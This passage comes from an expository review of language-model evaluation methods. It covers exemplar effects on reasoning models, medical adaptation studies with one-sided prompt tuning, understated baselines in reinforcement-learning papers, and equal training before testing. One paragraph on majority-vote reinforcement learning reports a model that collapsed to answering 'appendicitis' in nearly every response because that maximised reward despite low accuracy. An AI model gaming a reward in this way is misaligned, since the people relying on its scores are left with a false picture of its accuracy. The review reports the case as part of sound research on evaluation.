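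*SMMILE* (2025) found that models answering medical questions with images had a recency bias, so results depended on whether the most relevant exemplar came last. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) found that rewording the exemplars of a sentiment task lowered accuracy across model families, even though the labels stayed correct. In some cases, accuracy fell below the zero-shot score.

### Exemplars and reasoning models

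A year after Medprompt, some of the same researchers tested o1-preview, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length before answering. They reported that it scored 96.0% on MedQA with no exemplars, compared with 90.2% for GPT-4 Turbo with Medprompt.

The 96.0%, however, probably comes from an ensemble rather than a plain prompt. Microsoft puts o1-preview at 94.9% with a minimal prompt and reports that a majority vote over 15 runs added 1.1 points, which would give 96.0%. One of its charts also labels the o1-preview results as a zero-shot ensemble. With the minimal prompt, o1-preview's lead over Medprompt shrinks from the table's 5.8 points to 4.7, and on MedMCQA, a set of Indian medical entrance questions, from 4.8 to 2.3.

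Five random exemplars lowered o1-preview's MedQA score by 1.4 points, and five nearest-neighbour exemplars, chosen by the method that had helped GPT-4, lowered it by 2.2. Nori and colleagues suspect that several similar examples confused the model. On a Japanese licensing exam, however, random exemplars raised the score by 1.2 points and nearest neighbours raised it by 0.6. Voting over several runs improved scores on every benchmark.

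Running all of MedQA cost about $5 with GPT-4o and few-shot exemplars (88% accuracy), $50 with GPT-4o and Medprompt (92%), and $500 with five runs of o1-preview (96%).

Later experiments found larger losses from exemplars. In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) gave five open reasoning models the problems most similar to each test question from a pool of 114,000, with detailed solutions by the stronger model DeepSeek-R1. On AIME 2025, a 30-problem mathematics competition, one exemplar cut accuracy by roughly 6–16%, and three exemplars cut it by as much as 35%. The losses on GPQA-Diamond were smaller, up to 8%.

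Wang and colleagues identify two causes. The first is that when an exemplar closely resembles the question, the model may treat them as the same problem and copy steps that don't apply. Their example of this is weak. On a question about arranging the digits 1 to 8 into a number divisible by 22, the model reused the exemplar's split of those digits into two groups that each sum to about 18. Wang and colleagues count this as a mistake, but the digits in odd positions and those in even positions do each sum to 18 in any such number. The second cause is that the model sometimes failed to adapt a useful strategy from the exemplar. Having the model extract general lessons from the exemplar, then solve the question without seeing the exemplar, turned the loss into a gain. GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model, also improved with this method, from 34% to 48% on AIME.

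*Innate Reasoning is Not Enough* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reached the opposite conclusion from tests on similar open models. With five exemplars, a 32-billion-parameter model rose from 10.0% to 43.3% on AIME 2024. But its baseline looks broken, because without exemplars it scored 42.3% on the mathematics benchmark MATH, while an 8-billion-parameter model from the same series scored 64.3%. The paper also reports that many responses to the bare prompt contained fewer than 30 tokens (word pieces) of reasoning, so the exemplars may mostly have restored reasoning that the bare prompt failed to trigger. The 8-billion-parameter model, which had a more plausible baseline, fell from 36.7% to 23.3% on AIME 2024 with exemplars.

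Exemplars also show the expected format, and *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) argues that this is now their main use for strong models. In its tests, eight retrieved exemplars usually did no better than none. *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026) adds that prompt length itself impairs reasoning. Accuracy rose with the first additions to the prompt, but as the prompt grew, it fell below the accuracy with no exemplars.

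Exemplars can still help where a model fails to identify the relevant evidence. In *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction* (2026), models estimated patients' risk of disease from their medical histories. Exemplars raised the average ROC-AUC, a measure of ranking on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, from about 0.55 to 0.65. In an analysis of dementia cases, Qwen3-8B also paid more attention to specific signs such as stroke and delirium when given exemplars. Exam questions usually state the relevant findings and list the possible answers, so exemplars have less to add.

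### Medical exams with one prompt for every model

In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) gave 14 models the same prompt. Two general models, Qwen 3.7 Plus and GPT-5.6 Luna, shared the top MedQA score of 94.7%. MedGemma 27B, Google's open medical model, scored 92.0%. It beat some much larger general models, including Llama 4 Maverick at 89.9%, but tied with Qwen 3.5 9B, a general model a third of its size. MedGemma is ten months older than that Qwen model, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of medical training either.

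Memorized questions may have raised some of these scores. When Nananukul and Kejriwal showed the models only the answer options, the best model could reconstruct about a quarter of the questions. Models were 7.4 points more accurate on the questions they could reconstruct, but most of their correct answers were to questions they couldn't reconstruct.

Removing the answer options made a much bigger difference. Average accuracy across three exam benchmarks fell from 82.3% to 50.9%, with an LLM judge scoring the free-text answers. The two MedGemma models lost the most, 37.6 and 40.0 points, perhaps because medical tuning had made them more reliant on the options. On the newest benchmark alone, though, the smaller MedGemma lost about as much as the average model. Some of the drop must also come from questions that have several defensible answers until the options narrow them down. For example,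 in its reasoning about the runner's ribs, GPT-4 first named the internal intercostal muscle and dropped it only because it wasn't among the options.

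## Medical models and their starting models: a prompt chosen for one side only

*The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2025) tests whether medical training helps by comparing ten medical language models and two medical vision-language models, which also accept images, with their starting models. Each medical model began as a general model, such as Meta's Llama 2, which its developers trained further, mostly on biomedical text such as PubMed articles. The two models in each pair have the same architecture and size, so they differ mainly in their medical training.

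The developers had generally reported that adaptation improved performance, but often on weak evidence. The 12 medical models belong to nine families, and Jeong and colleagues found that the developers of six had compared their model with its starting model. Two of the six had partly allowed for the effect of the prompt, and none had tested whether the differences were statistically significant.

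Adapting a model to medicine sometimes adds more than medical content. Clinical-Camel-70B started from Llama 2 70B, which had no instruction tuning. Its developers trained it on PubMed articles and exam questions, but also on ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations. It was therefore trained to respond to requests, which Llama 2 70B was not.

### A separate prompt for each model

Jeong and colleagues treated the prompt as a setting to tune for each model. They wrote a small grammar that generates prompt formats with the same meaning but different layouts. A format might introduce the options with "OPTIONS" or "CHOICES", and put the option letters in round brackets, in square brackets or before a full stop. They sampled ten formats at random and added one they had designed by hand. They also drew ten sets of three exemplars from each benchmark's training questions. Combining the 11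 formats with the ten exemplar sets gives 110 prompts.

Each model then answered validation questions with every prompt. The evaluators kept the one with the highest accuracy:

$$p^{*}_{M}=\arg\max_{p\in P}\ \varepsilon_{\mathrm{val}}(M,p)$$

Here $P$ is the set of 110 prompts and $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{val}}(M,p)$ is the validation accuracy of model $M$ with prompt $p$. For zero-shot prompts, $P$ contains only the 11 formats.

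The search had two weaknesses. Nine of the 13 medical-knowledge tests are MMLU subjects with only 11 to 33 validation questions each. A model can get only 12 different scores on 11 questions, so many of the 110 prompts must tie, and the choice among them is mostly luck. The search was also unequal for a few models, because Jeong and colleagues kept any full multiple-choice format that a medical model's developers had published and searched only over exemplars. BioMistral-7B therefore had ten candidate prompts, while its starting model had 110. BioMistral still did better against its starting model than most of the other medical models did against theirs.

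### Deciding wins, ties and losses

To compare a pair on one test, Jeong and colleagues computed the difference in accuracy:

$$\Delta=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(\mathbf{1}\{f_{\mathrm{med}}(x_i)=y_i\}-\mathbf{1}\{f_{\mathrm{gen}}(x_i)=y_i\}\Big)$$

where $f_{\mathrm{med}}(x_i)$ and $f_{\mathrm{gen}}(x_i)$ are the two models' answers to question $i$ and $y_i$ is the correct answer. A question adds 1 if only the medical model gets it right, −1 if only the general model does, and 0 otherwise.

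They then used a bootstrap to judge whether the difference could be due to the choice of questions. They drew $N$ questions at random from the test, allowing repeats, and recomputed $\Delta$, doing this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the results formed a confidence interval. The medical model won if the whole interval was above zero, lost if it was all below, and tied if it included zero. Each draw kept the two models' answers to a question together, so questions that were easy or hard for both models didn't add noise to the difference.

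Suppose that on the 100 test questions in medical genetics, only the medical model is right on 12 and only the general model is right on eight. The medical model leads by four points, but the interval runs from about −5 to 13, so the result counts as a tie. A tie on a test this small is weak evidence that the models are equally good.

The table gives the results on medical-knowledge questions for seven language models. It leaves out the other three, all from the Med42 family, because their training data included these benchmarks.

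| Prompt and decoding | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot, free text | 9.0% | 56.2% | 34.8% |
| Three exemplars, free text | 12.4% | 49.4% | 38.2% |
| Zero-shot, constrained to option letters | 16.9% | 68.5% | 14.6% |
| Three exemplars, constrained to option letters | 11.2% | 74.2% | 14.6% |

The percentages describe 89 combinations of model and test. In the first row, the medical models won eight, tied 50 and lost 31. If adaptation had no effect, chance would produce about two wins and two losses. The first version of the study, *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Garg and colleagues, 2024), reported nearly the same results with three exemplars: 12.1% wins, 49.8% ties and 38.2% losses.

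Many of the 31 losses come from the format of the answers. In the free-text setting, a program looks for a correct option in whatever the model writes, and it marks the answer wrong if the text matches several options. Constrained decoding instead takes the most probable option letter, which reduces the zero-shot losses from 31 to 13. BioMedGPT-LM-7B lost on 11 of 13 tests with free text and on one with constrained decoding. Wins stay low in every row, so the study gives stronger evidence that adaptation brought little benefit than that it damaged the models' medical knowledge.

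Format also seems to explain some of the medical models' successes. Without exemplars, Clinical-Camel beat Llama 2 70B on seven of eight tests based on clinical notes. Three of those tests were short enough to add exemplars, and when both models had them, Clinical-Camel won none and lost two. Jeong and colleagues warn that Llama 2 70B may not answer reliably without exemplars, so the wins without them may overstate how much Clinical-Camel had improved on it.

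### Giving both models the medical model's prompt

Jeong and colleagues then repeated the comparison, giving both models the prompt that worked best for the medical model out of 110. Nobody checked whether that prompt suited the starting model, so the comparison was not controlled even though both models received identical text.

For Clinical-Camel, changing Llama 2's prompt reversed the result. With three exemplars and a prompt chosen separately for each model, Clinical-Camel won none of the 11 tests against Llama 2 70B and lost four (36.4%). When both models used the prompt chosen for Clinical-Camel, it won six (54.5%) and lost none. Clinical-Camel used the same prompts in both comparisons, so its scores did not change, and the reversal came entirely from lower scores for Llama 2.

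The prompts differed very little. Both models were instructed to answer a multiple-choice question about medical knowledge with an option from A to D. On MMLU's clinical knowledge questions, the format chosen for Clinical-Camel puts the words "Question" and "Answer" between double asterisks and follows each with an equals sign. The format chosen for Llama 2 puts three hash signs before each word and a colon after it. The options look identical in both formats. The exemplars may have differed too, so punctuation might not explain the whole effect.

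Across all seven models, the zero-shot win rate on medical knowledge rose from 9.0% to 74.2% when the evaluators chose the prompt for the medical model alone and also dropped the significance test. Without the test, the model with the higher raw score wins, so there are almost no ties and two equally good models would each win about half the time. The 74.2% is therefore less extreme than it looks next to 9.0%.

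The counts give a lower bound on the prompt's effect. If the evaluators had dropped only the significance test, the eight wins and 31 losses would have stayed the same, and each of the 50 ties would have become a win or a loss. Even if every tie had become a win, the win rate would have been 65.2%, so the one-sided prompt must have turned at least eight significant losses into wins. If the ties had split evenly, the win rate would have been 37%, and the prompt would account for the other 37 points.

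The zero-shot win rate rose from 28.0% to 60.0% on clinical notes and from 6.3% to 62.5% on questions about images. The lack of a significance test could explain the whole increase on images. With three exemplars and separately chosen prompts, dropping the test by itself raised the win rate of LLaVA-Med, a vision-language model, from 12.5% to 62.5%.

### Whether a tuned prompt is still zero-shot

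Jeong and colleagues chose among the zero-shot prompts using correct answers to the validation questions. They acknowledge that someone in a "truly" zero-shot setting may have no such answers. Their scores are therefore probably a little higher than that person would get.

This matters less for comparing two models, because in most pairs both models had the same help. The help was also small, since the validation answers only decided which of 11 layouts to use. Fine-tuning can gain much more from the same answers, and so can Medprompt, which shows the model solved questions. An evaluator who wants to avoid labelled data could average each model's score over the 11 layouts, but that would measure robustness to layout instead of best performance.

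Tuning the prompt separately for each model still affects the scores of recent models. *Importance of Prompt Optimisation for Error Detection in Medical Notes* (2026) used an automatic method to rewrite each model's prompt for finding errors in medical notes. Scores rose for nearly all models but by different amounts, and some of the largest gains were in the largest models, including GPT-5.

### Fine-tuned and newer medical models

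Medical adaptation did help when Jeong and colleagues fine-tuned both models in each pair on a benchmark's training questions. On medical knowledge, the adapted models won 53.8% of comparisons and tied the rest, with an average gain of 1.6 points. BioMedGPT-LM-7B, which had often lost with prompts alone, won on three of four tests. Fine-tuning teaches both models the answer format, so this comparison is better at detecting a difference in knowledge. On clinical notes, 90.7% of comparisons were still ties.

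Medical models fine-tuned from Llama 3 beat their starting models less often than most of those fine-tuned from Llama 2. This may be because newer general models have already learned much of the material used in fine-tuning. Public datasets for training general models often include PubMed articles, which are also the main source of training data for most of the medical models.

Results for newer medical models are more favourable. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) tested 61 models on medical benchmarks, including six recent medical models, and found that the medical models outperformed their general counterparts. Every model received the same prompt on a given benchmark, usually the one the benchmark's creators had published. In early trials, small models and medical models had more often ignored instructions about the answer format, so Warner and colleagues built a grader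 that accepts either the option letter or the text of the answer. The grader removes one disadvantage that medical models had in Jeong and colleagues' free-text results.

*Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (Buskila, 2026) compared the four-billion-parameter versions of Google's MedGemma and its general counterpart, Gemma 3. With the same template and temperature, MedGemma scored 53.3%, 6.8 points higher than Gemma 3. This gap is over four times the average gain Jeong and colleagues found after fine-tuning, so a slightly unsuitable prompt for Gemma 3 is unlikely to explain all of it, though only a separate prompt search could rule that out. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) also found a gain of about 17% for MedGemma 4B relative to its starting model, but Qwen3-8B, a general model, had the highest average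 in its tests.

The benefit still varies between pairs. *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (2026) found that MedQwen 2.5 7B improved on Qwen 2.5 7B, while MediChat-LLaMA 3 scored 0.59 on a diagnosis benchmark against 0.80 for Llama 3.1 8B. The second comparison is less informative about adaptation because, judging by their names, Llama 3.1 8B is from a later release than the model MediChat was built on.

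### Reinforcement learning and badly prompted baselines

A weak prompt for the starting model can also exaggerate the gain from reinforcement learning. In the usual method for mathematics, a model writes several solutions to a problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the solutions that reached the right answer more likely. Developers then report how much higher the trained model scores than its starting model.

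In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) re-tested published models with the same software and hardware. They tuned the sampling settings for each model, used its proper chat template (the layout of turns it saw in training) and allowed long answers. They also averaged ten runs on the smallest benchmarks, because one problem on AIME 2024 is worth 3.3 points and scores varied widely from run to run. The table shows a small starting model, DeepSeek's R1-Distill 1.5B, and three models that other teams made from it with reinforcement learning.

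| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 1.5B | 28.7% | 22.3% | 84.9% |
| Open-RS3 | 29.7% | 24.7% | 84.2% |
| STILL-3 | 34.7% | 24.0% | 86.6% |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0% | 30.3% | 87.8% |

Open-RS3's developers had reported 46.7% on AIME 2024. In the re-test, the model scored one point above its starting model. DeepScaleR improved on all three benchmarks, and Hochlehnert and colleagues consider it the only model in this group with robust gains. They class STILL-3 as showing no significant improvement, which may be slightly too harsh. STILL-3's six-point lead on AIME 2024 is more than twice the standard error from run-to-run variation, although that benchmark has only 30 problems and the lead mostly disappears on AIME 2025.

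Gains were larger for starting models that had no instruction tuning. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 64.3% on MATH-500, and Oat-Zero, a version of it trained with reinforcement learning, scored 79.4%.

*When Does RL Help Medical VLMs?* (Jeddi, Shaban and colleagues, 2026) tested medical vision-language models with the same decoding setting. The general model Qwen2.5-VL-7B averaged 56.5% on six benchmarks. Two medical models trained with reinforcement learning, QoQ-Med and MedVLThinker, averaged 57.2% and 53.6%, and OctoMed, a model fine-tuned on medical examples, averaged 62.2%.

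*Incorrect baseline evaluations call into question recent LLM-RL claims* (Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, 2025) examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning. Most reported a score for the starting model well below what its developers or standardised tests had found. One, *Spurious Rewards*, had caused surprise by reporting that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 from random rewards and 28.8 from correct ones. Its baseline for the model was about 49%, but Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.3%. With the higher baseline, the gains shrink to roughly six and 14 points.

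A reader objected that this calculation mixes two test setups. If the better setup also raised the trained model's score by 15 points, the original gain would still hold. Chandak and colleagues agreed that someone should re-run both models, but said that, to their knowledge, the trained models had not been released. They also pointed to two other papers that reported a score of about 64% for the starting model. Their evidence casts doubt on the reported gains but doesn't establish their true size.

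Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, retested publicly available trained models with a common set of prompts and matched numbers of samples. On AIME 2024, Open-RS3 fell from the reported 46.7% to 30.9% and STILL-3 from 39.3% to 31.5%, but DAPO-Qwen-32B rose from 50.0% to 51.6%. Because the standard setup changed scores by different amounts, these corrections can't simply be applied to other models. Tu and colleagues still think reinforcement learning works, but they want developers to give the starting model as many attempts as the trained one, because some report the trained model's best result from many attempts and give the starting model only one.

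Some of the gain remains even when both models get the same prompts and settings. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base with reinforcement learning and raised its accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. The trained model usually began its answers with "Alright". When the researchers forced the starting model to begin with the same word, it scored 13.2%, which recovers 35% of the gain. That share is uncertain, since forcing "Alright, I" gave only 11.6%, and the starting model's score ranged from about 8.2% to 10.3% between runs.

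Zhang and colleagues then let the starting model write the answer but substituted the trained model's preferred word piece wherever the two models' first choices differed, which was about 4% of the time. This raised accuracy to 18.4%, 5.2 points higher than with the opening word alone (95% interval 3.1 to 7.6 points). Fixed rules could not reproduce the later choices. Inserting "Wait" at set points, to imitate the trained model's habit of checking its work, cut accuracy to 4.5%. They did not search for the best prompt for the starting model, so better prompting might recover more of the gain than one opening word did.

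## Instruction tuning as practice for the test: rankings before and after equal training

Giving the starting model a better prompt only partly corrects an unfair comparison with its tuned version, because the tuned model may also have been trained on thousands of questions like those on the test. An evaluator can remove that difference by training both models on the same practice questions before testing them.

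Instruction tuning can raise a benchmark score by teaching the answer format, by giving the model practice at the same kind of task, or by improving the underlying ability. Suppose a four-option question is about what causes the tides, and the correct option is C, the Moon's gravity. An untuned model may have learned this fact but write a fifth option instead of a letter, so it needs to learn the format. A model that does reply with a letter may still favour option A, as small models often do, and practice on other four-option questions can weaken that tendency. But if the model hasn't learned what causes the tides, it needs to learn that fact.

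*Task Contamination* (Li and Flanigan, 2024) distinguishes test data contamination, in which a model's training data include the test's own questions and answers, from task contamination, in which the data include other examples of the same task, so that a supposedly zero-shot model has already seen some. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) uses a broader term, training on the test task, for any use of knowledge about the test during training. This includes adding instruction data to pretraining and choosing pretraining data by how well trial models score on benchmarks. The paper regards such training as acceptable or at least unavoidable, but considers training on the test items cheating.

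### Early evidence from instruction tuning

Wei and colleagues tested FLAN only on types of task that were not in its tuning data. Tuning helped less on tasks that resembled ordinary text prediction, because the starting model could already continue a sentence and instructions added little. FLAN beat its starting model on only three of seven commonsense and coreference tasks, most of which were posed as unfinished sentences. Models with eight billion parameters or fewer got worse at unseen tasks after tuning, perhaps because the training tasks used up their capacity.

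A later collection, Flan 2022, has 1,836 tasks and includes chain-of-thought examples. Longpre, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *The Flan Collection*, tuned a three-billion-parameter model on it, then repeated the tuning with one ingredient left out at a time. These are the scores with few-shot prompts:

| Tuning data | Tasks in the collection | Chain-of-thought tasks | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard, with chain of thought |
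|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 74.8 | 34.1 | 52.4 | 35.2 |
| No chain-of-thought data | 73.2 | 24.6 | 46.9 | 12.0 |
| No few-shot prompts | 62.2 | 28.6 | 38.7 | 23.3 |

Removing the chain-of-thought data hardly affected scores on the tasks in the collection, but it lowered the score on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, by 23 points when the model was prompted to write out its reasoning. Much of the benefit therefore came from practice at answering in that style. Some of it was broader, because the MMLU score also fell by 5.5 points.

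The format effect was even clearer when the few-shot prompts were removed from the tuning data. On the collection's own tasks, the model lost 12.6 points when tested with exemplars but only 1.3 without them. It then scored ten points lower with exemplars than without. An evaluator who gave every model a few-shot prompt would have underrated this one only because it had been tuned without such prompts.

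Longpre and colleagues describe MMLU as held out because it was not in the collection. It would not qualify under the stricter FLAN rule, because the collection includes FLAN's datasets, among them ARC's multiple-choice science questions. Their model scored 52.4% on MMLU, beating the 47.1% reported for OPT-IML-Max, which is 58 times larger. Better preparation for the test may explain part of that lead.

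This kind of overlap is still common. Chanda, Sureka and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Task Affinities to Optimal Allocations* that the datasets RTE and COPA appear in both FLAN and the SuperGLUE benchmark.

Li and Flanigan searched the tuning data of Alpaca and Vicuna, two early chatbots made from Meta's LLaMA, for instructions related to 16 classification datasets and checked the matches by hand. Vicuna's data contained 33 examples in the style of RTE, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, and Vicuna scored 10.6 points higher than LLaMA on RTE. Alpaca's data contained eight examples of sentiment classification, and Alpaca gained 14.6 points on SST-2, a sentiment dataset.

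The tuned model improved on LLaMA in all five cases where more than one example was found, and in only four of the 18 where none was found. The pattern is suggestive, but three of the five cases are Vicuna's results on similar inference datasets, and some exceptions are large. Alpaca gained 24.2 points on a dataset for which no examples were found, and Vicuna lost 23.2 on another. Where the examples did help, they probably taught the format and the labels, since 33 examples are too few to teach a model much about language.

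### Older and newer models after the same training

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues asked whether practice for the test explains why newer models score higher than older ones. They tested 56 base models, ranging from 70 million to 70 billion parameters, whose developers reported no fine-tuning. They split the models at November 2023 because developers began around then to report methods such as adding instruction data to pretraining.

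Newer models also tend to have had more pretraining compute, so the comparison has to allow for that. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues estimated each model's compute $C$ as six times its number of parameters times its number of training tokens, and fitted this equation:

$$A=\alpha\max(0,\log C-c_e)+\theta N+r+\epsilon$$

Here $A$ is the model's accuracy, $r$ the accuracy of guessing, and $\epsilon$ noise. Accuracy stays at the guessing level until $\log C$ reaches $c_e$, then rises at rate $\alpha$. $N$ is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so $\theta$ is the average advantage of newer models at equal compute. This advantage was 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems.

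They then fine-tuned all 56 models on the same data, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. Afterwards the gap on each benchmark was 0.5 points, which was not statistically significant. Older models gained far more, and some that had scored no better than guessing improved by more than ten points.

To test whether training on the test task alone could produce a gap as large as the original one, the researchers fine-tuned copies of the older models on the task. The copies scored 8.6 points higher than the unmodified models on MMLU and 22.3 points higher on GSM8K. After both groups received further training on the task, the gaps shrank to 0.6 points.

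Changing the format of the questions helps to separate practice from memorised test items. The alternative to multiple choice is cloze scoring, in which the model sees only the question, and the evaluator takes the option whose text the model rates most likely to come next. This table gives the size of the gap between newer and older models, in points, on the same questions in both formats:

| Benchmark | Cloze | Multiple choice |
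|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.8 | 6.8 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.1 | 12.0 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 11.4 |

In the cloze format, none of the gaps between newer and older models was statistically significant. At equal compute, the newer models were apparently better at multiple choice but knew no more of the answers. If they had memorised the text of the correct answers, they should have led in the cloze format too. This makes practice the likelier explanation, though it doesn't rule out every kind of contamination, because a model that had memorised only the answer letters would not lead in the cloze format.

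Equal training also changed individual models' rankings. On MMLU, models moved 4.8 places on average, and one moved 16. Before training, Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 models outperformed the Llama 2 and Pythia families, and every Pythia model scored close to chance. Afterwards, all three families had similar accuracy at the same compute. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, likewise found that fine-tuning on a task lifted weaker models above chance. A chance-level score with a few-shot prompt is therefore poor evidence of what a model could do after training.

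The gap did not close on every benchmark. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also tested the fine-tuned models on five harder benchmarks, without adapting the practice data to them:

| Benchmark | Gap before (points) | Gap after (points) | Still significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 1.4 | 0.2 | No |
| MuSR | 1.5 | 0.0 | No |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 2.5 | 1.5 | No |
| MMLU-Pro | 3.6 | 2.4 | Yes |
| MATH, hardest level | 1.6 | 1.3 | Yes |

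They suggest that the practice questions were too different from MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question, while most of the practice questions had four. When they removed six wrong options from each MMLU-Pro question, the gap fell from 4.9 points to 1.6 after training and was no longer significant, which supports this explanation. For MATH, they point to its heavier use of formula notation, but they did not test that, and the newer models may simply be better at hard mathematics.

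The gaps also shrank among 36 instruction-tuned and chat models, from 6.3 points to 0.1 on MMLU and from 15.4 to 2.7 on GSM8K.

Fine-tuning could equalise models for other reasons, such as settings that happened to suit the older ones. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tried five learning rates and gave each newer model its best one, while the older models kept the original settings. On MMLU, the older models went from half a point ahead to half a point behind, and neither difference was significant.

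A more serious difficulty is that practice can also teach the underlying ability. A model trained on 600,000 mathematics problems probably learns some mathematics as well as the format. The GSM8K result shows that older models could catch up with relatively little training, but not that they had the ability before that training. The MMLU result is easier to interpret because the cloze scores were already level before any fine-tuning.

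Comparing models at equal pretraining compute also misses progress in making smaller models perform as well as larger ones. Llama 3 8B performs about as well as Llama 2 70B and took a similar amount of compute to pretrain, so neither is ahead on this measure, but the newer model is almost nine times smaller and much cheaper to run.

### Whether benchmarks agree after equal training

If unequal practice distorts rankings, equal practice should make different benchmarks agree more closely. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tested this on 24 benchmarks with 61 open models of up to 14 billion parameters. They evaluated every model as released, then fine-tuned a separate copy on each benchmark's training questions and evaluated that copy. For each copy, they tried three learning rates and kept the version that did best on validation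 questions. This produced 1,464 fine-tuned models.

They measured agreement between two benchmarks with Kendall's tau, calculated over all pairs of models:

$$\tau=\frac{\text{pairs in the same order}-\text{pairs in opposite orders}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

The average tau between benchmarks rose from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks disagreed on average on how to rank 24% of model pairs before the training and 12% after it. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. One of the largest changes was for NQ-Open, whose average agreement with the other benchmarks rose from 0.23 to 0.74. NQ-Open is a set of search-engine questions with free-text answers, on which instruction-tuned models can lose points for wordiness.

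Higher agreement doesn't prove that the new rankings are more accurate, since fine-tuning could impose its own order. To check this, Zhang and colleagues measured perplexity, which indicates how well a model predicts ordinary text, on documents from 2025 that none of the models could have seen in pretraining. For base models, perplexity before fine-tuning predicted the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning well, with an average tau of 0.78, so the order seems to reflect something the base models already had. For instruction-tuned models, the average was only 0.51. Zhang and colleagues expected this because instruction tuning tends to improve benchmark scores while making a model worse at predicting general text.

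After training, a single factor explained 86% of the variation in scores, up from 70%, and this factor rose with pretraining compute. The models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, so some of the agreement probably arises because large models are easy to rank above tiny ones. Zhang and colleagues also excluded six benchmarks because of anomalies in fine-tuning, such as more than a fifth of the models failing to improve. Equal training presumably works less well on those benchmarks, so the average may somewhat overstate how well it works.

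### Reinforcement learning in place of a training set

Many benchmarks, including the AIME mathematics competition, have no official training set, so evaluators have to assemble one, and their choice can affect the result. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) fine-tuned a small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, separately on 1,000 examples from each of four reasoning datasets. Its accuracy on MATH500 varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset. They conclude that supervised fine-tuning is too unstable to serve as equal preparation for reasoning tests.

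Their replacement uses reinforcement learning on the benchmark's own questions, almost entirely without answers. It begins with ordinary reinforcement learning on one question whose answer is known, which mainly teaches the format. The model then practises on the benchmark questions without their answers. It writes 32 solutions to each, and the most common final answer stands in for the correct one. The reward for solution $j$ is

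$$R_j=\mathbf{1}\{a_j=\mathrm{majority}(a_1,\dots,a_{32})\}$$

where $a_j$ is its final answer. If 20 of the 32 solutions end in 12, those 20 receive the reward, even if the correct answer is 15.

Majority voting works only if the model is already reasonably competent, which is why the labelled question matters. When Wang and Heckel skipped the labelled stage on a clinical benchmark with four possible diagnoses, the model learned to answer "appendicitis" in 99.93% of its responses. This near-unanimity earned almost the full reward, but accuracy was only 25.0%. Training first on one labelled case for each diagnosis made the method work, raising the accuracy of the small model Gemma-3-1B from 21.9%, worse than guessing, to 42.3%.

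A model trained on test questions may overfit to them. Wang and Heckel trained several models on half of MATH500 and found almost the same accuracy on the other half. The method also made benchmarks rank models more similarly, raising the rank correlation between GSM8K and MathQA, another mathematics benchmark, from 0.58 to 0.91. In a test with a small model, the method took 6.6 times as long as direct evaluation, while supervised fine-tuning took 32 times as long.

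The evidence on stability is weaker than it looks. When Wang and Heckel changed the single labelled question, MATH500 accuracy varied by less than one point, but the rest of the training used the same benchmark questions every time. For supervised fine-tuning, they made a much larger change by changing the whole dataset. They also used only 1,000 examples, while Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used 600,000 and argued that equal training requires enough data for the benefit to level off. More data might have reduced the variation.

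Wang and Heckel then applied the method to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and to models that other teams had made from it with fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. In the published results, the tuned models scored 27 points higher on average than the original. After the extra training, this gap almost disappeared, though DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which was trained on a much stronger model's solutions, kept a consistent advantage.

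A comparison of Llama models on MATH500 shows the same pattern. After equal training, the starting model rose from a published 0.6% to 40.5%, while a version tuned with reinforcement learning fell from 50.0% to 46.3%, so the tuned model's lead shrank from 49.4 points to 5.8. The 0.6% score almost certainly reflects a formatting failure. The tuned model's drop is odd because extra practice should not make it worse. The likely reason is that the "before" scores come from the original papers, while the "after" scores come from Wang and Heckel's setup, which limits answers to 3,072 tokens. Their comparison therefore changes the test conditions as well as the training. This could matter a lot for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, because published MATH500 scores for the model without further training differ by about 15 points.

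The finding that the lead nearly disappears is better supported, because it comes from running all the models under the same conditions. Wang and Heckel infer that many published gains came from familiarity with the task rather than better reasoning. But their preparation is reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, which may also improve reasoning. They do show that most of the published methods gave these models little that a short training run with one labelled answer could not. Such a run supplies almost no new information, so it presumably draws on abilities the starting model already had.

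### The model as released and the model after training

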